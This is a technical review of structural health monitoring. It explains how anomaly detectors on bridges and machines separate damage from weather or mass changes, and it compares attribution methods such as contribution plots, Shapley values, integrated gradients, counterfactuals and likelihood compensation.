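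Strain gauges would also separate a change in stiffness from a change in mass, because a uniformly softer structure stretches 4.17% more under the same truck. Gauges near a local crack may show a change that distant ones don't. This spatial detail matters more than the extra readings, because gauges on both halves of the beam above could reveal which side had cracked.

*A New Approach to Model Updating in Symmetric Structures*, by du Bois, Lieven and Adhikari, calls the common methods based on frequencies alone "categorically incapable" of finding a unique solution for symmetrical structures. Mode shapes can resolve the ambiguity, because local damage usually distorts them, and damage on the left distorts them differently from damage on the right. But mode shape measurements tend to be less accurate than frequency measurements.

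For this reason, du Bois and colleagues used mode shapes only to find the direction of a change and used frequencies to estimate its size. In a laboratory test on a welded rectangular frame with diagonal braces, they changed the tension in one brace and tracked how pairs of frequencies approached each other and then veered apart. This let them estimate differences in joint stiffness across the frame's two symmetry planes. They could not resolve the remaining rotational symmetry from the data, so they solved for the average stiffness and those two differences instead of four independent corner values.

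Ordinary mode shapes would not separate the uniform stiffness loss from the uniform mass increase, because neither changes the pattern of movement. Mass-normalised mode shapes would. These have a scale set by the structure's mass, which engineers can find by measuring the force from a shaker but not from traffic recordings alone. Together with the frequencies they give the flexibility matrix, which relates static forces to deflections:

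G = Σ_n φ_n φ_nᵀ / ω_n²

where φ_n is the nth mass-normalised shape and ω_n is 2π times its frequency. A uniform 4% stiffness loss lowers each ω_n² by 4% and leaves φ_n alone, so G rises by 4.17%. The added mass lowers ω_n² and φ_n φ_nᵀ by the same 4%, so G stays constant, as the truck's deflection does. Doebling and colleagues describe tests on two bridges in which Aktan and colleagues compared flexibility estimated from vibration with the deflections under loaded trucks.

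The choice of measurement affects how well this works. In research that Doebling and colleagues review, Fox compared mode shapes of a beam before and after a saw cut. A single number for how similar two shapes were was relatively insensitive to the cut, while graphs of the relative changes along the beam located it best. Chance and colleagues found that calculating curvature from measured mode shapes caused unacceptable errors and measuring strain directly gave much better results.

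A physical model adds knowledge rather than measurements. If weighbridge records and an inspection rule out a 4% increase in mass, an engineer can hold mass constant in the model and attribute the frequency change to stiffness. Friswell and colleagues used a model to calculate frequency shifts for a catalogue of likely kinds of damage, then looked for the best match to the measured shifts. This method can identify only causes in the catalogue, and it cannot distinguish causes that produce identical shifts.

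The model may also be wrong. *Fundamental Problems in the Application of Structural Identification Procedures to Damage Detection*, a Caltech thesis, found that non-uniqueness was among the most serious problems with simulated data, while model error was the most serious with experimental data. Even with large model errors, the experiments could narrow the damage to one substructure, which is less precise than identifying the exact member but enough to direct an inspection.

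### What unlabelled data can reveal

Worden, Farrar, Manson and Park (2007, reproduced by UC San Diego) list "fundamental axioms" of structural health monitoring. One holds that unsupervised learning, which uses no labelled examples of damage, can establish whether damage exists and where it is, but that finding its type and severity generally requires supervised learning, which uses such examples.

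The worked example supports the claim about type, but it also shows that labels may not be enough, since no number of them would separate the stiffness loss from the added mass. The claim about location holds only if the features contain enough spatial information. Frequencies cannot distinguish mirror-image locations, and the single score in the Hawk aircraft tests showed no discernible difference between positions on the wing. A separate score for each sensor might do better, because damage may affect nearby sensors more than distant ones.

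Severity is hard to infer from the score for the same reason as type. A distance of 5.71 can come from a small loss of stiffness throughout a structure or from a single crack, which may be far more dangerous if it is in a critical member. A small shift can also accompany serious damage, as the Z24 bridge's ruptured tendons showed, so the score cannot serve as a general scale of danger.

Dixit's *Discussion about the Axioms of Structural Health Monitoring* argues for removing this axiom from the list because a fundamental truth cannot contain the word "generally". It also cites a prototype Mars drill that diagnosed several ways of getting stuck without supervised learning. The objection to the wording is fair, but the drill is a weaker counterexample because its designers probably gave it descriptions of the faults to look for, which can take the place of labels.

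Dixit also disputes the axiom that assessing damage requires comparing two states of the system. Railway inspectors, for example, can tap a rail and judge from the sound whether it is damaged, without having heard that rail when it was intact. In this case, knowledge of a mechanism replaces a baseline. The detectors considered so far use a baseline but no knowledge of mechanisms, so they can show that two sets of data differ but not why.

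### Features that respond to both damage and weather

A further axiom is that without "intelligent feature extraction", a measurement that is more sensitive to damage is also more sensitive to changing operational and environmental conditions. This follows directly for a single natural frequency, because a crack and warm weather both change it by changing the stiffness k. A mode that responds more strongly to stiffness at a particular joint therefore responds more strongly to both cracks and temperature at that joint.

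Combining features can break this link. In the worked example, the ratio of the second frequency to the first is 1.25. Weather that changes both frequencies by the same percentage leaves the ratio at 1.25, but the local damage raises it to 1.287, an increase of 2.9%. The ratio's standard deviation when the structure is healthy is about 0.71%, so the increase is about 4.2 standard deviations. An engineer could therefore detect the local damage despite the weather. However, the ratio doesn't respond to a uniform loss of stiffness, which may be real deterioration.

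Above freezing, warming moved the Z24 bridge's first two frequencies in opposite directions, so a simple ratio of the two would have increased the effect of temperature instead of removing it. This is a reason to learn how temperature affects the frequencies from a full year of healthy data, as Peeters and De Roeck tried to do, rather than assume it.

Dixit would drop the condition about feature extraction, because sensing and later processing are separate steps. In Dixit's version, greater sensitivity to damage always brings greater sensitivity to conditions that affect the same measured quantity. That is reasonable for a raw measurement, but the condition matters for anomaly detection because a detector scores processed features. As the frequency ratio shows, processing can reduce the effect of weather more than the effect of damage.

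### Detectors that are right for the wrong reason

The features discussed so far describe the structure, but a detector can also give correct alarms by relying on features that don't. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended gestures. Yan's first configuration is a close parallel, because its score largely followed the level of vibration.

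Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for the effect in three kinds of detector. One test used photographs of 15 types of manufactured products and materials, in which people had marked the defective pixels. The researchers traced each anomaly score back to the pixels that contributed to it, then compared those pixels with the marked defect.

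An autoencoder distinguished defective bottles from sound ones well, with an AUROC of 0.95. In one photograph, a bottle had a large patch of contamination in the centre, but its anomaly score came mainly from fine details near the edge. The network had reconstructed the contamination more easily than some normal parts of the bottle, whereas anomaly detection with autoencoders relies on the opposite. The alarm was correct, but an inspector who followed its explanation would have looked in the wrong place.

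Kauffmann and colleagues measured the mismatch by subtracting explanation accuracy from AUROC. They defined explanation accuracy as the cosine similarity between the pixel contributions and the marked defect, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. For the bottles, the difference was 0.69, which implies an explanation accuracy of about 0.26.

This measure is somewhat harsh. An explanation spread evenly over only a quarter of the marked pixels would have a cosine similarity of just 0.5, even though every pixel in it belonged to the defect. AUROC and cosine similarity are also different quantities, so the difference between them has no natural unit. The individual photographs are better evidence that the explanations were in the wrong place.

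The 2020 study attributes the effect mainly to the structure of the detectors rather than to misleading training data. One detector scored each photograph by its distance from the training photographs. With many thousands of pixels, these distances become similar, and the score approaches the squared distance from the average photograph. In photographs of wood, the ordinary grain therefore added more to the score than the small holes, which were the actual defect. Vibration spectra could have the same problem, since a shifted peak may affect a few frequency bins while harmless variation affects hundreds. Training on more data from the undamaged structure would not necessarily fix this.

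In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested how a detector based on distances to the nearest training photographs behaves when conditions change. They kept the five product types on which it performed well. Explanations of its scores showed that a good part came from fine-grained background variation unrelated to the defects.

The researchers then changed the software that shrank the photographs before scoring. The new method smoothed transitions between pixels, which improved image quality but removed much of the fine variation. Anomaly scores fell, and the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

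Blurring the photographs before scoring largely solved the problem. The distance-based detector then had an F1 score of 0.94 with the old software and 0.93 with the new. These results are stronger evidence than the mismatch measure because the explanation identified a specific weakness, a change in conditions exposed it, and removing the suspect information restored the accuracy.

Both studies used images, and the 2024 study leaves anomaly detection in time series to future work, but a similar failure is plausible on a bridge. If a detector's scores depend partly on electrical noise, installing quieter sensors could lower the scores and cause the detector to miss later damage, even though the data had improved.

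An engineer could test for this before changing any equipment by filtering out a frequency band that contains only noise and scoring the same recordings again. If many alarms disappear, they depended on something other than the structure's vibration. The test doesn't require knowing where the damage is, so it can be used on a working bridge, where nobody can mark the defect in advance as people did in the photographs.

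## How is an anomaly score divided among sensors and frequencies?

Filtering out one frequency band and scoring the recording again shows how much of the score came from that band. Attribution methods extend this idea by assigning a share of the score to each sensor and frequency. They differ in how much computing they need, the units of their results, and their reference, which is the healthy record or average they compare with the unusual recording. Changing the reference can change which sensor an engineer inspects first, even when the detector and the alarm stay the same.

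### Reconstruction error for each input

PCA and autoencoders already produce a reconstruction x̂ of every record and add up the squared differences to get the score. The terms of that sum are the simplest attribution:

c_i = (x_i − x̂_i)²

For one of Yusuf's tables, with 308 frequencies and five channels, an engineer can add the terms over the frequencies to get five bars, one per sensor, or over the sensors to get a curve of error against frequency. Either sum takes almost no extra computation once the score exists. Each term is the squared difference between the input and the model's own reconstruction, so the bars are in squared units of the input. The difference before squaring is easier to interpret, because its sign shows whether the bridge vibrated more or less than the model reproduced at a given frequency, such as 3.7 Hz.

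Process engineers call these charts contribution plots and have used them with PCA in chemical plants since the 1990s. Structural engineers have used them to locate damage. *Principal component analysis of Piezo-Sensor Array for damage localization* (De Boe and Golinval, 2003) found the largest errors at sensors on the damaged part of a structure. *Multiway principal component analysis contributions* (2018) reports accurate localisation on an aircraft turbine blade.

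One bad input spreads error to others, a known weakness that process engineers call smearing. PCA compresses all the inputs into a few directions and then expands them again, so a reading that is too high also distorts the reconstruction of every input that normally varies with it. An autoencoder's narrow middle layer has the same effect.

*Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (Alcala and Qin, 2008) uses three sensors to show how dividing a score among sensors can mislead. Suppose that healthy readings, measured from their averages, satisfy 0.80x₁ + 0.50x₂ + 0.33x₃ = 0 apart from noise, and that PCA scores any departure from this relation. If sensor 3 alone reads too high, sensor 1 gets 64% of the score, sensor 2 gets 25% and sensor 3 only 11%. These percentages stay the same however large the fault is, and even if the faulty sensor is 1 or 2 instead.

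Alcala and Qin's remedy is to ask how far the score would fall if an engineer corrected one input by the best possible amount. The answer is

RBC_i = (x_i − x̂_i)² / c̃_ii

where c̃_ii is the fraction of a change in input i that remains in its own residual. They prove that if one sensor is faulty and all the others read exactly their healthy averages, no other sensor can get a higher value than the faulty one. It can still tie. In the three-sensor example all three values are equal, because correcting any one of the sensors restores the relation. In a simulation with six sensors and 2,000 faults, the corrected measure identified the faulty sensor in 90.9% of the cases that the reconstruction error detected, compared with 78.3% for the plain residuals.

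Once the engineer undoes any scaling, the best correction, (x_i − x̂_i)/c̃_ii, estimates the fault in the sensor's own units. Cartocci, Costante and colleagues (2022), in *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis*, used it on 18 sensors of a light aircraft, adding artificial offsets of up to 3 m/s to recorded airspeeds. They also kept a running total for each sensor, adding 0.01 each time it ranked first and subtracting 0.005 each time it did not, and named the sensor as faulty when its total reached 0.2. This takes at least 20 readings, or two seconds, and it greatly reduced false identifications. A bridge monitor could do the same over hours or days.

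Damage is harder to trace to its source than a faulty sensor, because a sinking pier changes the readings of many sensors together. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, simulated two simultaneous sensor faults. Plain residual contributions to the reconstruction error identified them correctly in at most 7% of cases. Ranking the sensors by how far each was from its own healthy average worked better overall than any of the three contribution methods they tried. They advise using contributions only when the principal components have a sound physical interpretation.

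The simulation by Van den Kerkhof and colleagues favours the simple ranking because each fault was an offset in an individual reading. That ranking would miss two correlated frequencies that move apart while each stays within its usual range. Still, it takes only a minute to check, so an engineer should look at it before anything more elaborate. They also found that smearing tends to be worse among correlated inputs, and neighbouring frequencies in a bridge spectrum are usually strongly correlated.

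### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. In attribution, the inputs are the players and the score is the winnings. The share of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here p is the number of inputs, S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have their measured values. The last bracket is the change in the score when input i joins S. The factor before it weights each change so that φ_i is the average change over all the orders in which the inputs could join.

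The formula leaves open what to put in place of the inputs outside S. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, use the healthy mean. They prove that for the squared Mahalanobis distance the whole sum then reduces to

φ_i = (x_i − μ_i) · [ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]_i

where Σ is again the covariance matrix. The general formula needs a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with p, but these products appear anyway in the calculation of D², so the attribution costs nothing extra. The shares add up to D². They have no physical unit, because D² counts squared standard deviations. *Robust covariance estimation and explainable outlier detection for matrix-valued data* (2024) takes up the same split for observations that form a table, as a spectrum from several sensors does.

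In example A, the uniform 4% loss of stiffness, both frequencies are 4.04 standard deviations below their means. Because they vary independently in healthy data, each contributes 4.04² ≈ 16.3 to the score, whichever is counted first. In example C, the local damage, the first frequency's share is 32.7 and the second's is 0.

The choice of reference matters much more when inputs are correlated. For example, suppose two frequencies have a correlation of 0.9, and one day the first is three standard deviations above its mean and the second is one above. D² is then 24, over the alarm limit of about 9. If the second frequency had stayed at its mean, D² would have been 47, because the two would have been even further apart. If only the second had moved, D² would have been 5. Averaging over the two orders gives the first frequency ½ · [47 + (24 − 5)] = 33 and the second ½ · [5 + (24 − 47)] = −9.

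Another common choice is to replace a missing input with the value one would expect from the inputs that are present. With the first frequency three standard deviations up, the second would be expected at 2.7, and D² for that pair is only 9. The shares change accordingly:

| Replacement for a missing frequency | Share of first frequency | Share of second frequency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy mean | 33 | −9 | 24 |
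| Value expected from the other frequency | 16 | 8 | 24 |

Both rows follow Shapley's formula exactly. The second frequency appears to reduce the alarm when the healthy mean is used, but accounts for a third of the alarm when the expected value is used. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser prefer the mean partly because the expected value requires assumptions about the distribution of the data and can take a lot of computation.

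Shapley's rule also solves the three-sensor problem when the healthy mean is the reference. A sensor that reads its healthy average gets no share, so the entire score goes to sensor 3. Process engineers had already used this split, which they called partial decomposition. In simulations by Van den Kerkhof and colleagues, it was the best of the three contribution methods for two simultaneous faults, though it could not guarantee the right answer.

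*Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) applied Shapley values to PCA reconstruction errors, averaging over the likely values of missing inputs given the others. The test data were 11 specifications of cars, such as weight and engine size. In each of 957 trials, Takeishi replaced one specification of one car with the highest value in the test set. The altered specification had the largest Shapley value in 48.4% of trials and the largest reconstruction error in 31.6%. It ranked in the top three by Shapley value in 80.1% of trials and by reconstruction error in 60.5%. The specification with the largest Shapley value was therefore the wrong one in just over half of the trials, though some errors were unavoidable because a car that already had nearly the highest value barely changed.

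### SHAP on an autoencoder

An autoencoder has no closed formula like the one for D², and 1,540 inputs form about 10⁴⁶³ groups S, too many to evaluate. SHAP is a family of methods for computing or approximating Shapley values for such models. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, evaluates only a sample of the groups. For each group, it fills the missing inputs with values from a background set of records, which serves as the reference, then runs the model and averages the outputs. It then fits a weighted linear model to these averages, whose coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

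Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, proposed a procedure that explains individual reconstructed values instead of the total score:

1. Rank the inputs by reconstruction error and keep the largest ones until they account for a set part of the total, 80% in the display for users.
2. For each of these, treat its reconstructed value as the model's output and use Kernel SHAP to find which other inputs influenced it.
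3. Compare the direction of each influence with the error. An input that pushed the reconstruction away from the measured value contributes to the anomaly, and one that pushed it towards the measured value offsets it.
4. Display the results as a table, with contributing inputs in red, offsetting inputs in blue, and darker shades for stronger influence.

If a sensor near a pier records strong vibration at 3.7 Hz but the autoencoder reconstructs it as weak, the engineer would see that frequency at the start of a row, followed by the other sensors and frequencies that made the reconstructed value low. Their influences are in the units of the reconstructed value, such as log power, so they are closer to a physical quantity than shares of an anomaly score are.

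Explaining a single reconstructed value takes a lot of computation. With the 200 background records that Antwarg and colleagues used and, say, 2,000 sampled groups, it requires 400,000 runs of the autoencoder.

Antwarg and colleagues tested the method on artificial records in which x₅ should equal x₁ + x₂ and x₆ should equal x₃ + x₄. They corrupted x₅ or x₆ in 5,000 records. The explanation contained the expected inputs in all but seven, and a larger background set corrected those seven. The expected inputs for a corrupted x₅ were x₁, x₂ and x₅, so the test shows that the method can find a broken relation, but not that it can identify which of the three values is wrong.

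Another test replaced the inputs in the explanation with their average values, which should make a record look less unusual. For 400 anomalies in credit-card data, this lowered the mean anomaly score from 0.0252 to 0.0173. Replacing randomly chosen inputs lowered it to 0.0181, a reduction about nine-tenths as large, so using the explanation to choose the inputs added little on this dataset.

The method did help people at a car manufacturer who reviewed 114 unusual warranty claims, each with about 1,000 features. For more than 85% of the claims, the first one to three features in the explanation were enough to show why the claim was unusual. Antwarg and colleagues interviewed only four of the reviewers and had no comparison group.

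Takeishi objects that Kernel SHAP fills in missing inputs as if they were independent of the rest, although an anomaly detector relies on the dependence between inputs. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) lists several industrial uses of Kernel SHAP with autoencoders and concludes that the reliability and stability of the explanations remain unresolved.

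### A surrogate with named features

Even an accurate division among 1,540 inputs leaves an engineer with 1,540 numbers. One way round this is to explain a second model, a surrogate, that predicts the detector's score from a shorter list of quantities with physical names. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Run the detector on many records and store the scores.
2. Compute named features for the same records, such as the frequency of the highest peak between 3.5 and 4.2 Hz, or the ratio of vibration power at two sensors.
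3. Train the surrogate, usually a large set of decision trees, to predict the stored score from the named features.
4. Compare its predictions with the detector's scores on records that it has not seen.
5. Divide each predicted score among the named features with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP that follows the branches of the trees and obtains Shapley values without sampling groups.

Yusuf used this technique on the Z24 bridge, with 92 spectral features. *AnoMili* (2022) describes a version for the data bus of military aircraft. For each suspicious message, the program trains a tree model to approximate an autoencoder's anomaly score near that message, and TreeSHAP identifies the most influential features.

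Training takes most of the computing time, and each explanation afterwards is fast. Each feature's share is in the units of the anomaly score, even though the feature itself has physical units. For example, an engineer might see that a drop in the first peak from 3.88 to 3.76 Hz added 0.3 to the score.

Step 4 is essential because TreeSHAP explains the surrogate, not the detector. *On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2021) builds surrogates from a small subset of the original features and measures how well they approximate the detector by their accuracy on unseen records. Even a highly accurate surrogate can attribute the score to the wrong feature if several named features rise and fall together, since the trees can predict the score from one while the detector responds to another.

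Another limitation of decision trees is that they can hardly predict scores higher than those they trained on, because they average the training examples that end up in the same branch. A surrogate for a bridge detector therefore needs high-scoring records, and an owner with only healthy data has few or none. Adding records from a damaged bridge solves that problem but changes the reference from which TreeSHAP measures shares. That reference is usually the average prediction over the training records, so if half of them came from a damaged bridge, it no longer represents the healthy state.

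### Gradients and heat maps

For a neural network, the gradient of the anomaly score is how much the score would change with a slight change in each input. A saliency map shows the size of the gradient for each input. Computing the map takes only one backward pass through the network, but it describes small changes around the unusual record and doesn't compare that record with a healthy one.

Integrated gradients add that comparison. The method moves in a straight line from a reference record x′ to the unusual record x and adds up the gradient along the way:

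IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F( x′ + α(x − x′) )/∂x_i dα

where F is the score. In practice, a program evaluates the gradient at perhaps 50 to 300 points on the line. The shares add up to F(x) − F(x′) and have the units of the score. For D² with the healthy mean as reference, the integral gives exactly the same result as the formula of Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, so the shares in examples A and C are unchanged. Differences between the two methods arise with more complicated scores or different references.

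*A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (Sipple and Youssef, 2022) uses the nearest normal record in the training data as the reference. Machines often have several normal states, such as heating and cooling, so the method first groups the normal records and draws candidate references from each group. On a bridge, the nearest healthy record would probably come from a day with similar weather, so the attribution would leave out much of the difference between winter and summer.

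They show that two references close to each other give nearly the same attribution. They also describe an unusual record that is equally far from two normal states. The attribution falls entirely on the first input when the record is compared with one state, and entirely on the second when it is compared with the other. They accept both attributions as valid, but an engineer who sees only one would have no hint that the other exists.

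One test used a ventilation unit for office buildings with a failing temperature sensor. Technicians had marked which of the unit's 12 measurements were relevant to the fault. Across this unit and an aircraft engine with a fuel-pressure fault, integrated gradients matched the experts' choices significantly better than SHAP or LIME (which fits a simple model around one record).

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the output and passes the score back through the network. Each neuron k hands its relevance R_k to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they supplied:

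R_j = Σ_k ( a_j w_jk / Σ_i a_i w_ik ) · R_k

where a_j is the activity of neuron j and w_jk is the weight of its connection to k. This basic rule keeps the total roughly constant from layer to layer and needs one backward pass. The analyst doesn't choose a reference, which is convenient, but Sipple and Youssef count the lack of an explicit comparison against the method.

When the input is a spectrogram, which shows vibration power over time and frequency, each of these attributions appears as a heat map on top of it. Grad-CAM produces a coarser map because it uses the network's last convolutional layer, where each point covers a whole region of the spectrogram. The axes of these maps are in seconds and hertz, but the colours have no physical unit.

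When a detector takes raw acceleration as input, its heat map marks moments in time rather than frequencies. Researchers on rotating machinery therefore transform the signal into frequencies, switch individual frequencies on and off, transform it back and run the model again. *CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also divides a fault classifier's output between the frequency at which a machine rings and the rate at which a defect strikes it. This suits a damaged bearing, which produces impacts at regular intervals as it turns. Ordinary traffic produces no such regular impacts on a bridge, so the plain frequency version is more relevant to bridges.

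### A comparison on a wood planer

A detector with a higher AUROC doesn't necessarily give better explanations. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues, 2026) compared two autoencoders on sound from an industrial wood planer. The study tested machinery rather than structures, but both autoencoders score spectrograms by reconstruction error, as many bridge detectors do.

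The data were 7,562 ten-second recordings. Both networks had the same design and trained on recordings of normal operation. One learned to reproduce complete spectrograms, while the other, a masked autoencoder, learned to fill in small patches covering 30% of each spectrogram. Both received complete spectrograms during scoring. People then marked the seconds in which a broken, stuck or uneven board was audible in 46 faulty recordings, and the researchers compared the marked times with the peaks of six kinds of heat map.

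| | Plain autoencoder | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, main run | 0.916 | 0.902 |
| AUROC, mean of five runs | 0.885 ± 0.032 | 0.864 ± 0.048 |
| Best F-score against the marked seconds | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The F-score combines the share of marked seconds that the map detected with the share of its peaks that fell in marked seconds. The masked network had a higher F-score than the plain network with all six kinds of map. The masked network's best map was a saliency map, while the plain network's best was the reconstruction error at each point.

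A second test replaced the highlighted parts of the spectrogram with the network's reconstruction and measured how far the error fell. The masked network again did better throughout, and its error map did best. The test favours error maps because replacing the points with the largest errors removes those errors directly.

The gap in AUROC is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the study doesn't show that masking makes detection worse. The consistent advantage in explanation is more convincing, but the F-scores come from only 46 recordings, chosen because the fault was clearly audible. The scores also measure whether a map marked the right second, not the right frequency.

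Yan's masked autoencoder failed as a detector on the KW51 bridge when it scored complete images, and Yan concludes that masked autoencoders in general fail this way. But the masked network on the wood planer scored complete spectrograms and still reached an AUROC of 0.902. Patch size may matter, since the AUROC fell to 0.636 when Elrashid and colleagues hid 30% of the picture in patches of 16 by 16 points instead of 4 by 4. If masking is adopted for its explanations, detection therefore needs to be tested again on the structure itself.

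### The smallest change that would remove the alarm

A counterfactual explanation is an altered copy of the record that the detector would accept as normal. In example C, the alarm would stop if the first frequency were 3.939 Hz instead of 3.886 Hz. In example A, both frequencies would have to rise, from 3.919 to 3.957 Hz and from 4.899 to 4.946 Hz. These are the smallest changes, measured in standard deviations, that bring D down to its limit of 3.03. The method's main advantage is that it gives its result in hertz. The analyst doesn't choose a reference record but has to choose how to measure the size of a change.

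The same idea appeared earlier as fault reconstruction, which underlies the corrected contributions of Alcala and Qin. *ABIGX* (2023) describes fault reconstruction as finding the adjustment that returns a fault score to normal, and points out that most such methods adjust one variable at a time. This would fail in example A, because the frequency left unadjusted would still be 4.04 standard deviations from its mean, which is enough to keep the alarm on.

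For an autoencoder, a program usually searches for the altered record x′ by gradient descent on

L(x′) = s(x′) + λ · d(x, x′)

where s is the anomaly score, d measures how far x′ is from the original record, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers small changes. Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, ran 75,000 steps of this search for their explanations. An unrestricted search altered practically every signal, which gave an engineer little idea where to look. They therefore selected the signals with persistently high reconstruction error and allowed only those to change.

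They tested this on a water-pump rig with eight signals and on a truck with eleven:

| | Pump: all signals | Pump: selected signals | Truck: all signals | Truck: selected signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of signals changed | 100% | 16% | 99% | 17% |
| Altered records that the detector accepted | 72% | 67% | 93% | 99% |

In the version with selected signals, the researchers set λ to zero, so nothing in the formula kept the changes small. The resulting change is confined to few signals but is not necessarily the smallest possible. The selection also depends on reconstruction errors, so smearing could cause the wrong signals to be selected.

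In one truck recording, a signal had gone flat, although it normally followed a neighbouring signal with a correlation of 0.99. The counterfactual replaced the flat line with a curve that followed the neighbour again, so an engineer could conclude that the sensor had broken. For an unbalanced rotor on the pump rig, the counterfactual showed lower vibration than the recording at two accelerometers. Many faults raise vibration, so an engineer needed knowledge of the machine to identify the unbalanced rotor.

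Finding an acceptable counterfactual also does not show that the alarm was genuine. On the pump rig, the search with selected signals found an acceptable altered record for 1,885 of 2,788 correct alarms and 1,068 of 1,573 false ones, or 68% in both cases.

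## Do these attributions explain the structure or only the model?

An exact attribution can still mislead an engineer. It may explain a different number from the one that triggered the alarm, or the model may depend on something other than the condition of the structure.

### Explaining the prediction instead of the error

Some monitoring systems predict one measurement from others and raise an alarm when the measured value is too far from the prediction. One example is Peeters and De Roeck's model of the Z24 bridge, which predicted each natural frequency from temperature. For such systems, Idé and Abe prove that LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients are "deviation-agnostic", meaning that they give the same result whatever the measured value was.

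Suppose that a model fitted to a healthy bridge predicts its first natural frequency, in hertz, as

f(T) = 4.10 − 0.01 T

where T is the air temperature in degrees Celsius, which averages 10 °C. Temperature is the only input, so its Shapley value is simply the prediction for the day minus the prediction for an average day. The observed frequency does not appear in that calculation:

| Temperature | Observed frequency | Observed minus predicted | Shapley value of temperature | Temperature change that would restore agreement |
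|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 4.00 Hz | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 °C | 3.90 Hz | −0.10 Hz | 0 | +10 °C |
| 20 °C | 3.90 Hz | 0 | −0.10 Hz | 0 |
| 20 °C | 3.80 Hz | −0.10 Hz | −0.10 Hz | +10 °C |

On a 10 °C day, temperature gets an attribution of zero whether the bridge vibrates at the expected 4.00 Hz or at a worrying 3.90 Hz. On a 20 °C day, its attribution is −0.10 Hz even if nothing is wrong with the bridge.

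Explaining the error f(x) − y, where y is the observed value, gives the same attributions as explaining the prediction f(x), so it doesn't solve the problem. Integrated gradients add up slopes, and subtracting a constant leaves every slope unchanged. A Shapley value averages differences between outputs with and without an input, so y cancels. LIME fits a straight line to the model near the record, and y only moves that line up or down, leaving its slope at −0.01 Hz per degree.

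Idé and Abe also showed this on an artificial surface with two inputs. They kept the inputs fixed and set the observed value first above the surface and then below it. LIME, Shapley values and two versions of integrated gradients each gave the same scores in both cases.

### Likelihood compensation

The last column of the table comes from the alternative that Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, introduced and that Idé and Abe later developed. Likelihood compensation holds the observed value fixed and searches for a small correction δ to the inputs that would bring the prediction into line with it. For a single record, the search minimises

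(y − f(x + δ))² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) · Σ_i δ_i² + ν · Σ_i |δ_i|

where σ is the typical size of the model's error. The penalty λ keeps the corrections small, and ν sets many of them to exactly zero so that the explanation names only a few inputs.

Without the penalties, the example requires 4.10 − 0.01(10 + δ) = 3.90, so δ is +10 °C. The penalties reduce this slightly, to 9.6 °C if σ is 0.02 Hz, the temperature has a standard deviation of 8 °C, and the analyst standardises the temperature and sets λ to 0.5 and ν to 0.1. If no nearby temperature would produce the observed frequency, the search stops where the slope of the model reaches zero.

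A correction of +10 °C means the bridge vibrated as it normally would on a 20 °C day. A thermometer reading 10 degrees too low would explain this, but so would a stiffness loss of about 5%, since (3.90/4.00)² ≈ 0.95. The method cannot attribute the change to stiffness loss because stiffness is not an input to the model. If a second thermometer also reads 10 °C, the engineer can rule out a faulty thermometer but must still find out why the bridge no longer follows the healthy model.

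The method also relies on the observed frequency being roughly right. If it is badly wrong, for instance because the software picked the wrong peak in the spectrum, Idé and Abe consider the attribution problem ill-posed for any method.

### An office building on a public holiday

Idé and Abe applied likelihood compensation to an office building in India. A commercial program predicted the building's total power consumption from 12 inputs describing the weather, time of day and date. The researchers could run the program but had no access to its workings or training data. Before starting, they interviewed ten professionals, who most wanted to know how uncertain a forecast was and to diagnose anomalies after the event.

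One month of hourly data contained two obvious anomalies, on 2 October and from 18 to 20 October. Idé and Abe calculated one set of corrections for each day from its 24 hourly readings. Around Thursday 19 October, the building used power as if it were a weekend, and the largest corrections were to the time of day and to the inputs that marked a day as Saturday or Sunday.

The 19th was a national holiday, as was 2 October. Idé and Abe concluded that the equipment was probably fine and that the program lacked a full calendar. LIME showed little beyond the usual weekly pattern. The number of standard deviations between each input and its average followed the weather but did not explain the anomalies. Idé and Abe could not calculate Shapley values or integrated gradients, because they had neither training data nor a suitable reference record.

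The case shows how an explanation can direct attention to a missing variable. The model had no input for holidays, so the corrections did not identify the holiday, but "like a weekend" is a useful clue to someone who can check the date on a calendar. A bridge model with no input for stored rails or frozen asphalt might produce a similar clue, though an engineer would probably find "like a warmer day" harder to interpret.

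Idé and Abe report that the professionals highly appreciated the insights, and IBM, where both work, has built the method into a product. They give no ratings and did not compare diagnoses made with and without the explanations, so the feedback supports the method's usefulness in this case but doesn't measure how much the method improves diagnosis.

### Which detectors the result covers

The proofs require the observed value y to be separate from the inputs x. With the Mahalanobis distance, PCA and an ordinary autoencoder, the observed data are the input, so a different observation generally changes both the score and how it is divided among the inputs.

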